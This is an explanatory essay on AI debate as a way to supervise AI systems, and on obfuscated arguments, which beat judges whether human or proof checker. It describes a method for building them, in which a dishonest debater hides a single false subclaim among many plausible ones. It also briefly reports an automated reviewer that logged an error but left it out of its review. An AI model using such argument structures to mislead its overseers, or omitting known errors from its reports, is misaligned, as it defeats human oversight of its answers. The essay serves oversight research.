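# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate when the judge is a machine verifier

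## AI debate and the arguments whose flaw neither side can find

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too long or difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge with fewer resources than either picks the winner after checking a small part of the argument. Proponents hope that training systems to win these debates will teach them to give true answers, because an equally skilled opponent can expose a false one.

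In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people act out AI debates and found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed although neither can feasibly find the flawed step. The judge in those debates was a person, but a judge can also be a machine verifier, a program that judges claims by fixed rules. The strictest example is a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules. Test suites and simulators are less strict.

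Programs like these already provide much of the supervision in AI training. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count automatic rewards (numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs, test cases for code) among the core drivers of recent progress. Debate is for tasks that these rewards don't cover. Their example is an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. A good result depends on many small choices that the task doesn't specify, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one.

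### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original game in *AI safety via debate*. The game is zero-sum. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debates serve mainly to train the systems. If honesty is the best way to win, a system that plays many rounds against copies of itself should end up honest, and a user can later take its opening answer and skip the debate.

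"AI Safety via Debate" first illustrates the method with the choice of a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument and never list the beaches, the prices or the February weather. A debater who switches to another line ("wait, no, Hawaii") loses.

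The arguments that the debaters could pursue form a tree. The question is at the top, the subclaims that support an answer are below it, and each subclaim is supported by smaller ones, down to leaves small enough for the judge to check directly. The whole tree may be far too big for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to attack, and the first breaks that one up in turn, until they reach a leaf and the judge decides who was right. If an opponent who badly wants to find a mistake can choose any path and still ends at a sound leaf, that is evidence that the rest of the tree is sound too.

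*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of how far a debate can narrow a dispute. One system writes a large code change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the coder traces the function on that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library call doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the code change.

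Counting primes is a cleaner case for the theory. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number x and how many lie below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for either the lower or the upper half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Numbers of up to 100 bits give 2^100 candidates, but the debate ends after about 100 halvings, and the judge does only some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

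### What the 2018 proposal promised, and on what assumption

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system may hand it a witness, a piece of data such as a factor or a proof that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly, it can settle questions in NP. A debate with moves x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on lets it settle any question q whose answer is "yes" exactly when

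∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The formula means that Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on, until H accepts. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit and the simulation of a deterministic process for exponentially many steps. A weak judge could therefore, in theory, settle enormous arguments.

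The judge is a program both in this theorem and in the one experiment the 2018 paper reports. In the experiment, two debaters took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the lying debater had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Both debaters could search thousands of continuations before every move, which is a lot for such a small game, so the result is weak evidence about arguments too large for the debaters themselves to work through.

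The theorem depends on giving the debaters arbitrary computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues could cite for an exact count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, so at 200 bits an honest Bob would need something like 2^100 steps before he could answer. In *AI safety via debate*, they present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Still, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2024 paper, identifies this requirement as the limit on the original framework, whose honest strategy has to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps.

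In practice, the proposal needed a weaker claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

### The experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI started to test the claim with people in every role, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

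The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical one asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Such problems need little mathematics but confuse people badly, and the right answer follows from understanding the problem. The team dropped a question about slinkies because debaters could point to video of the behaviour but couldn't explain it.

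Online workers often judged carelessly, so the team screened them. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, because a judge who knew physics would have spoiled the experiment. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a call for volunteers to attack the rules, also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters for two months or more.

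Free-text debates went badly, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater made two to four claims within 250 characters and then objected to the other's claims. The other side could concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the topic of the next round. Whoever won the last, narrowest round won the debate.

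This exposed a new trick. In the iceberg debates, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean the ice together with its air bubble in one place and the ice alone in another, depending on which suited the claim under attack. Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement, since that copy doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient. People can't be copied, so the human debaters substituted backtracking, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

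By the end of 2020 the list of tricks and remedies looked roughly like this.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the team added |
| --- | --- |
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Fixed rounds of claims and objections |
| Made true claims that misled when taken together | An extra question in each round: which answer do these claims favour? |
| Shifted the meaning of a word | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
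| Went back to the same question over and over | A small payment, out of the debater's score, for choosing where to go next |
| Overstated a probability to win most of the time | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

One failure remained after all of this. Elizabeth Barnes had found an early case while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet went farther. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where. Under the rules of the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

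### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, gave the problem its name and its conditions. An argument is obfuscated in their sense when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, and when in addition:

- a small number of flawed steps is enough to make it invalid;
- it is so large that no naive way of walking through it is likely to hit one of them;
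- neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong;
- the honest debater has no means of persuading the judge that, if the honest argument had contained a flaw, the opponent would have been able to show it.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In a toy case about the factors of a very large number, the honest side might well meet the challenge, because its proof is short and mistakes in it would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano saw no way for the honest side to meet it on the physics questions.

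They also described how to build these arguments. The debater starts with an answer that may or may not be true and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way. After many repetitions, either the answer was true all along or the debater has collected false but plausible claims from which a false conclusion follows easily.

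An appendix presents the recipe in pure logic, which makes it easier to see why 50% is the right number. Suppose the debater must defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that it considers as likely as not, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, it's the first. If A is true, it's the second, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Someone who has no idea whether A is true can't tell which claim is false. To defend A, the debater picks a new even-odds statement B and claims that B implies A, and also that if B implies A, then A is true. It splits the claim "A implies F" in the same way, using a third statement, C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

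Each further round of splitting halves the chance that any particular claim is the false one. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 claims, only one of them false. An honest opponent who has to guess at each split would reach the false claim in one of every 1,024 debates, on average. Access to everything the dishonest debater knows wouldn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false.

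Honest and dishonest arguments can look the same to the judge. In both cases, one side thinks a long, complicated argument is unlikely enough to contain a flaw that it can be trusted, and the other side says it probably contains one but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct even if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments as trees for comparison. With less than half of each tree expanded, each already had around 30 subclaims, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater there, the judge often has to be at least 99% sure of the leaf, so a careful lay judge who is 97% sure would side with the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano thought that requiring this much certainty was probably too much to ask.

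Researchers looked for signs that would identify an obfuscated argument and found none that they trusted. Such an argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led its author to believe the answer, but an honest expert's argument may not either, because the expert relied on trained intuition and now has to rebuild the case in steps that a layperson can check. For the same reason, length doesn't reliably distinguish the two. An expert may sense that an argument is suspect. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that she might notice if someone avoided the simpler energy argument for a mechanics problem, but that for quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Even in mechanics, the debater would have to turn that suspicion into something the judge could verify.

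Why obfuscation is fatal to debate depends a little on the scoring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw under the classic rules. If a dishonest debater can always force a draw, debate no longer rewards honesty. Barnes said that the team worried about draws as much as losses.

The evidence for all this is thinner than its influence might suggest. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes said in the interview that the team had mostly written a number of arguments and checked them informally. She didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. Several years earlier, Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the theoretical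 worry that optimal play can be computationally out of reach. The experiments showed that people could produce such situations in ordinary language, on ordinary physics, without any cryptography. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and take the experiments as a sign that debates may drift towards obfuscation by themselves in some settings, which a handful of hand-written arguments can't establish.

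Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate could verify much less than they had hoped. More than four years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed the problem as an area of active research.

### When the judge is a program

A fix for obfuscated arguments must give debate both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a dishonest debater with a false claim cannot reliably win. Obfuscated arguments break soundness. A judge could easily restore it by rejecting every long argument in which the opponent alleges a flaw without locating it, but then honest experts with long arguments would also lose, which breaks completeness. It is hard to achieve both properties when the honest debater has about the same computing power as the dishonest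 one.

The theory also has a standard model of the human judge, which is a black-box oracle. The debaters can query it, but they can't see why it gave an answer or derive its next answer from its rules. A database that answers queries but hides its contents is an oracle in the same sense. Li and colleagues write the judge as a function that takes a question, coded as a string of bits, and returns 0 or 1.

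The usual model of debate, as Irving describes it, already includes a machine verifier. This verifier consults a human oracle and would give a safe answer if run in full, but that would take too many steps, and debate is a way to skip most of them. A proof checker differs in that it consults no human, which may matter a great deal. Both debaters can read its rules and work out for themselves whether it will accept any given step.

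Before it encountered obfuscation, the OpenAI team avoided questions about formal mathematics because it was fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. A year later, two of the same researchers published a recipe for obfuscated arguments. Its clearest example is written in formal logic and involves no ambiguous wording or judge fatigue. If a proof checker judges the leaves of that argument tree, and 1,023 of the 1,024 pass, can the dishonest debater still win?

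## Why the flaw stays hidden, and why a new judge alone does not help

The flaw nearly always stays hidden if the judge looks at only one leaf per debate. An opponent who guesses ends up at a true leaf in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and the proof checker correctly accepts it. The opponent has the hard job of steering the debate to the false leaf, and a better judge doesn't make that easier.

### A number that both sides know isn't prime

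The standard illustration is factoring. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 isn't prime. The calculation takes only thirteen squarings and a few doublings, and it gives no hint of what the factors are. Tests of this type stay fast for numbers hundreds of digits long.

Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend the claim that 8,633 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into nine blocks (2 to 12, 13 to 22, and so on up to 83 to 92) and claims separately that each block contains no factor of 8,633. If all nine claims were true, 8,633 would be prime, so the reasoning is valid. The first eight claims are true, but the ninth is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

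Anyone can find that out by trying a few divisions. With a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two secret primes, the debaters can run the quick test and know that some block contains a factor, but no publicly known method can tell them which one in a feasible time on ordinary computers. Barnes and Christiano used just two blocks in their example, the numbers below some X and the numbers above it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, uses many intervals covering the whole range, so at most two of the claims are false.

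Refuting the argument is as hard as factoring. If an honest debater could always say which block holds the smaller prime, we could find that prime by repeatedly halving the block and asking which half holds it. This would take about 1,024 questions, because the smaller prime has at most 1,024 bits. A debater who could reliably find the flaw could therefore break RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. The dishonest debater only has to write "no factor here" once per block.

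A machine judge could settle this particular dispute by running the quick test itself, but it would then be answering the original question and ignoring the debate. It can do this only because the question has a short, direct proof. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can give the judge such a proof.

### What a single path can find

Suppose the dishonest debater splits every claim into 10 subclaims and the debate lasts 6 rounds. The tree then has 10⁶ leaves, one of which is false. An opponent who guesses in every round has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

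How much does the quality of the judge matter? Let a be the probability that the judge rules correctly on a leaf, and let ε be the probability that the debate reaches the false one. A debater whose whole argument is sound wins with probability a. A debater with the obfuscated argument wins with probability

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = a − (2a − 1)ε.

The difference between them, (2a − 1)ε, is what a debater gains by being honest. With ε at one in a million, a person who judges 97% of leaves correctly gives the honest debater an advantage of 0.94 wins per million debates. An infallible proof checker raises this to 1 win per million. Both advantages are too small to have a noticeable effect on training. With the proof checker, honest debaters no longer lose 3% of debates to the judge's mistakes, but dishonest debaters' win rate also rises for the same reason, from 97% to 99.9999%.

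Repeating the debate doesn't solve the problem. An opponent who guesses afresh each time needs about three million debates for a 95% chance of hitting the false leaf. Checking all million leaves takes less work and is certain to find the flaw, if someone can write them all out.

The opponent's skill, on the other hand, matters a great deal. If the opponent picks the right branch with the same probability in every round, the chances after six rounds are these:

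| Chance of picking the right branch in one round | Chance of reaching the false leaf |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (pure guessing) | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

Even if the opponent has a fairly good sense of where the error lies, its chance of exposing the error falls quickly over several rounds. Still, with a 12% chance of exposure, a debater that plays thousands of training rounds would lose often enough to affect what it learns. Obfuscation defeats debate when the opponent's choices are close to guesses.

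These figures assume that one false leaf overturns the whole conclusion. In an everyday example from Li and colleagues, Alice says that 50 of the 99 published papers on a topic support a claim, and the majority decides. If one of the 50 is wrong, the majority flips, so Bob has no better option than to check all 50.

### Questions that neither debater can answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving built a formal model that shows where recursive debate fails. They begin by representing the human judge as a single oracle, as is usual, and assume that both debaters can predict its every answer. One debater writes out a full transcript of an argument, the other reads it and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. No flaw can stay hidden in this setup, because the second debater recognises a wrong step when it reads one.

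An AI system may answer a question quickly by using a shortcut it learned from its training data. Justifying that answer in steps that a person can judge might take a transcript about as long as the entire training set, which is too long for the AI to write out.

They therefore add a second oracle, D, to represent what the debaters know, alongside the judge's oracle, J. Each answers a query with 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "I don't know". Whenever J answers 0 or 1, D gives the same answer, and D also answers 0 or 1 to some queries for which J returns ⊥. They also assume that a program with access only to J can compute any answer that D gives, although it may need many more steps.

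Recursion would help here by reducing how much the first debater has to write. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only D can answer, and justifying each of them to J takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument then has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the first debater writes the 1,000 short steps, the opponent disputes one, and the first debater expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. More levels reduce the writing further. In the tree with 10 branches and 6 rounds, the first debater writes 60 subclaims instead of a million leaves.

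But the opponent has to know which step to dispute, and for some queries D returns ⊥ too. One example is "Does N have a prime factor between these two numbers?" when N is the product of two large secret primes. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that this gives the first debater a new way to lie, by filling the transcript with queries that neither side can answer and writing 0 after each. If one of the zeros is wrong, the opponent can find it only by expanding all 1,000 steps, which brings the work back to a million steps.

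This derivation doesn't require J to be a person. If J is a proof checker, the debaters can predict its verdict on any leaf they look at. But in the first round of the six-round debate, the opponent has to choose among ten branches with 100,000 leaves each. Even if the opponent knows exactly how the checker treats each leaf, it can't tell whether a branch contains a false leaf without searching through the leaves.

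It is an open question how common such queries are outside cryptography. A reader commenting on the post suspected that obfuscated arguments may often be hard to build, because the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves without contradicting itself. A co-author replied that weak versions are easy to find. For example, when asked for the best item of some kind, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases Bob can win if he gets more computing time, and one can test whether the verdict changes with who gets the extra time. Factoring is harder to deal with because there is no partial progress toward finding a factor.

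### Planting a question with a known answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered a possible repair. The dishonest debater in effect claims it can answer a whole class of hard questions, such as whether an interval contains a factor. The challenger can test that claim by asking a question from the same class whose answer it secretly knows.

In the factoring case, the challenger picks two large primes, multiplies them and shows the product to a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the debate. The copy must identify which intervals contain a factor. If it again answers "none", the challenger reveals the two primes as the witness. A machine verifier is a good judge here because it only has to multiply the primes and compare the result with the product shown to the copy.

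In each round of the full protocol, the challenger can either dispute a step of the transcript, as before, or plant a question. If the copy solves the planted question, the challenger must go back to disputing a step. Otherwise, the challenger may move the debate onto that question, where it holds the witness and can win.

For this to work, the challenger must produce a hard question together with a witness for its answer, even though neither debater could have answered the question if simply given it. The opponent must also be unable to tell planted questions from those that come up in real debates. If the challenger's primes were all a little too small, for example, the copy could learn to recognise the planted questions and say "I don't know" only to those.

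The first of these conditions can fail outright. A cryptographic hash function h turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and the only known way to find an input that gives a desired output is trial and error. One problem based on h is to find, given a random string x, a string w such that h(x, w) begins with a long run of zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w by computing one hash. But a challenger who wants to plant an instance needs an x and a matching w, and finding even one pair is as hard as the problem itself.

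A small change to the problem makes planting easy. The task is now to find w such that h(x, w) = y, given random strings x and y. The challenger picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w) and presents only x and y. Nobody who hasn't seen w can feasibly tell this y from a random string. The freedom to choose the output seems to help. The same trick works for other well-known hard problems. To plant a group of mutually connected points in a network, the challenger picks the points first and then adds the connections.

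Brown-Cohen and Irving tried one rule requiring every class of debated questions to be plantable. Whenever a question of the form "is there a w that this program accepts?" can come up, the question with the program's verdict reversed must be about as likely to come up. The challenger then picks an input and a w at random, runs the program, and asks whichever version makes w a correct answer. But the rule also allows problems that no debater can be expected to solve. For example, it is easy to decide whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. The reversed question, whether there is a route longer than that without repeated points, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

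A reader raised the simpler objection that the copy can just answer "I don't know". Even a fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of the planted number, whereas in the real debate the dishonest side might know the factors and hide them. One author replied that a series of such answers would count as evidence only if there were also an argument that the planted and real questions are about equally hard, and that they didn't know how to state such a similarity assumption in a plausibly useful way. Their later work with other colleagues instead has one debater assign probabilities to subclaims.

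### How often language models find known flaws

Researchers also plant flaws to test how well language models find errors. There is little evidence on obfuscation itself. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that none of the earlier language-model debate experiments they reviewed dealt with it. Error-finding tests at least indicate how well an opponent can locate a flaw that somebody has planted or already found.

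In *ProReviewer* (2026), automatic reviewers read 115 papers, each with one injected error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of the papers, and a competing system built on a far larger model did so in 21%. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) got higher figures with ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, such as a removed statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best setup found 71.6% of the errors.

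A debater couldn't count on a 71% success rate, however. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were justified. In a debate, it would have to choose a single comment and rely on it entirely. Pooling different systems helped a lot, but rerunning the same model three times found nothing new, which is a problem for debates between copies of one model. Litvak also warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and a similar concern applies to planted factoring questions.

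Knowing that something is wrong and knowing what is wrong can come apart. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks, using solutions that experts had checked. Some of the flaws were deliberate, but those in the medical answers were genuine mistakes by language models. The best results on four of their datasets were:

| Dataset | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the actual error (accuracy) |
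| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| University-level theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% |

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The theorem questions show no gap. In the hardest task, the arguments had the right verdict on whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts.

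Newer models still make mistakes when they can compare a flawed text with a sound version, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot do. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw. Each version was about 1,050 words long, and the two typically differed in 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Its true ability is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models and estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid.

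Mathematical proofs are closer to what a proof checker handles. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. The models had particular trouble with flaws that are visible only in the argument as a whole. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used a much smaller set of 21 proofs. GPT-5.4 classified 16 correctly when it read each proof as a whole, and an agent that worked through the steps one by one did better.

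None of these tests reproduces an obfuscated argument. Most of the flaws had been planted by researchers or found by experts, whereas even the debater who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where its flaw is. Success rates on real obfuscation could therefore be far lower. Still, the results support the view that the opponent is the bottleneck. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. The judge's raw capability didn't predict whether debate would help.

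In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often write formal proofs with local errors that the same models reject when they are given the faulty step in isolation. The study's proof-checking program receives the complete proof, checks it line by line and reports the first substantive error.

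## Arguments written out in full and checked by machine

A proof checker that goes through every line of the obfuscated logic argument always reaches the one false claim among the 1,024, so the dishonest debater loses even without an opponent to point out the error.

### How a proof checker tests a step

A proof checker is a program that takes in a formal statement and a proof written as a list of steps. It tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps under fixed rules of inference, and it accepts the proof if every step passes and the last one is the statement. In Lean, a popular system for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* that once the kernel has accepted a proof, a reviewer only has to judge the statement, with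 its definitions and assumptions.

The easiest formal proofs to follow come from SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. If they can, the solver outputs an assignment that satisfies them, and anyone can check it quickly. If they can't, the solver outputs a step-by-step refutation. A small example from Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, has three variables, which we can call x, y and z, and six conditions:

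1. x or y or z
2. x or y or not z
3. x or not y
4. not x or y
5. not x or not y or z
6. not x or not y or not z

The solver claims that no choice of true and false satisfies all six. Its refutation adds five lines:

| Line | New condition | Lines it relies on | Why it follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | x or y | 1, 2 | If both were false, line 1 would make z true and line 2 would fail |
| 8 | x | 7, 3 | If x were false, line 7 would make y true and line 3 would fail |
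| 9 | not x or not y | 5, 6 | If both x and y were true, line 5 would make z true and line 6 would fail |
| 10 | not x | 9, 4 | If x were true, line 9 would make y false and line 4 would fail |
| 11 | contradiction | 8, 10 | Line 8 makes x true, so line 10 fails |

To test a line, the checker assumes that the new condition is false and works through the listed earlier lines in order. Each one forces the value of another variable, until the last one contradicts the values already set. The checker doesn't have to search, because the solver has listed which lines to use, and the check doesn't depend on what x, y and z stand for.

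If the solver leaves out line 9, line 10 relies on a line that doesn't exist, and the checker rejects the whole refutation, even though the claim is true and the other three lines are fine. The checker has to be this strict because if it allowed even one unsupported line, a dishonest solver could write "contradiction" on that line and refute anything.

The checker has to test every line, so its work grows with the length of the proof. Each test takes very little computation, however, and doesn't depend on how the solver found the line. Szeider classes the solver and all its output as adversarial, meaning that a fault there can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem. He proved this within Lean for every possible stream of input, including garbled and malicious ones. A dishonest debater in the solver's place couldn't produce a false theorem either. Users still have to trust Lean's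 kernel with its three standard axioms, the compiler and runtime that execute the checker, and a short piece of code that reads the incoming data. They also have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the claim they intended, because the checker can't do that.

### The factoring dispute before a proof checker

Both sides of the dispute over 8,633 can now submit their arguments in full.

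The honest debater claims that 8,633 isn't prime. The proof combines the general theorem behind the quick test with a calculation showing that the remainder here is 7,020. The calculation starts with 2 and uses thirteen squarings and five doublings, taking the remainder after each. The first values are 4, 16, 256 and 5,105. The checker confirms 5,105 from 256² = 65,536 = 7 × 8,633 + 5,105, and the others in the same way. The last squaring, 2,419², leaves 7,020, which isn't 1, so the proof is complete.

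For a 2,048-bit number, the same proof needs 2,047 squarings, and the debater has to write down about a megabyte of quotients and remainders. Neither the debater nor the checker needs to know a factor. Barnes and Christiano gave their honest debater an argument of this kind, consisting of a test result and a proof that the test is always right.

The dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime because none of nine blocks of numbers contains a factor. For the block from 2 to 12, it can write out eleven divisions, each with a remainder, and the checker accepts them. It can do the same for the next seven blocks. In the last block it gets as far as 88, but 89 divides 8,633 exactly, so it can't write a valid line for 89. The checker therefore rejects the proof without anyone having to guess which block to challenge.

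With a 2,048-bit number, the dishonest debater fails much earlier, because there are far too many divisions to write out. Shorter proofs exist for the blocks that contain no factor. For example, a proof could consist of writing the number as a product of two primes and showing that neither lies in the block. But the dishonest debater can't prove even its true claims this way, because it doesn't know the primes, and if it did, the product would prove that the number isn't prime.

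A proof checker moves the burden of proof from the critic to the claimant. Under the rules of the human experiments, the claim "no factor here" stood until the opponent refuted it, whereas a proof checker treats any unproved claim as a gap. The recipe for obfuscated arguments relies on subclaims that the debater itself considers at most 50% likely to be true. This uncertainty hides the flaw in a debate without a proof checker, but when every subclaim needs a proof, the dishonest debater has none to give for these.

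Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that if there is enough computing power to check every step, both debaters can write out their entire proofs and no elaborate debate is needed. They had in mind a checker that was a machine-learning model trained to imitate a person, which could make mistakes. A formal proof checker avoids that weakness, but only for arguments that someone can write as formal proofs. How useful it is therefore depends on how long those proofs can be.

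### How long a proof can be

Machine-checked arguments can be very long. The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether we can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A computer can check a successful division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but showing that every division of the first 7,825 fails took a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They split the problem into a million cases and used about 35,000 processor hours to solve them and 16,000 to check the proofs.

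Heule and colleagues describe such a proof as a giant heap of random information from a human point of view, but the checker doesn't need it to make sense to people. They estimated that the search would have taken about 300,000 hours with standard settings, and then tuned the solver by hand to make it nearly ten times faster. The tuning didn't have to be trustworthy, because a bad choice could only have wasted time.

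The program that checked those 200 terabytes could itself contain bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the same result, using a checker that had been proved correct. This required regenerating the proof and converting it to a more detailed format, which increased its size from 175 to 389 terabytes. Checking took 2,608 processor days but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The slowdown from using a verified checker has since shrunk. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a verified checker ran as fast as a leading unverified one on 64 proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, although the timings come from one busy laptop and are only indicative.

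*Schur Number Five* (2017) reports an even larger proof, of more than two petabytes in compressed form. Proofs of this size are harder to store than to check, and researchers have stopped keeping them. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty hexagon. The solver sent its proof straight to a verified checker as it produced it. Szeider later solved the problem again and turned 174 terabytes of refutations into a Lean theorem without saving any of them. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes a procedure that checks each proof, records a short digital fingerprint of it and deletes the proof.

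Proofs that began as human mathematics are shorter but much harder to write, because someone has to translate the ideas into formal steps. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, shows how slow this used to be. Ferguson and Hales proved it in 1998. Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in 2003, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* presented the result in 2015. An ordinary processor can check in about five hours that the conjecture follows from three subclaims, but checking the subclaims takes much more computation.

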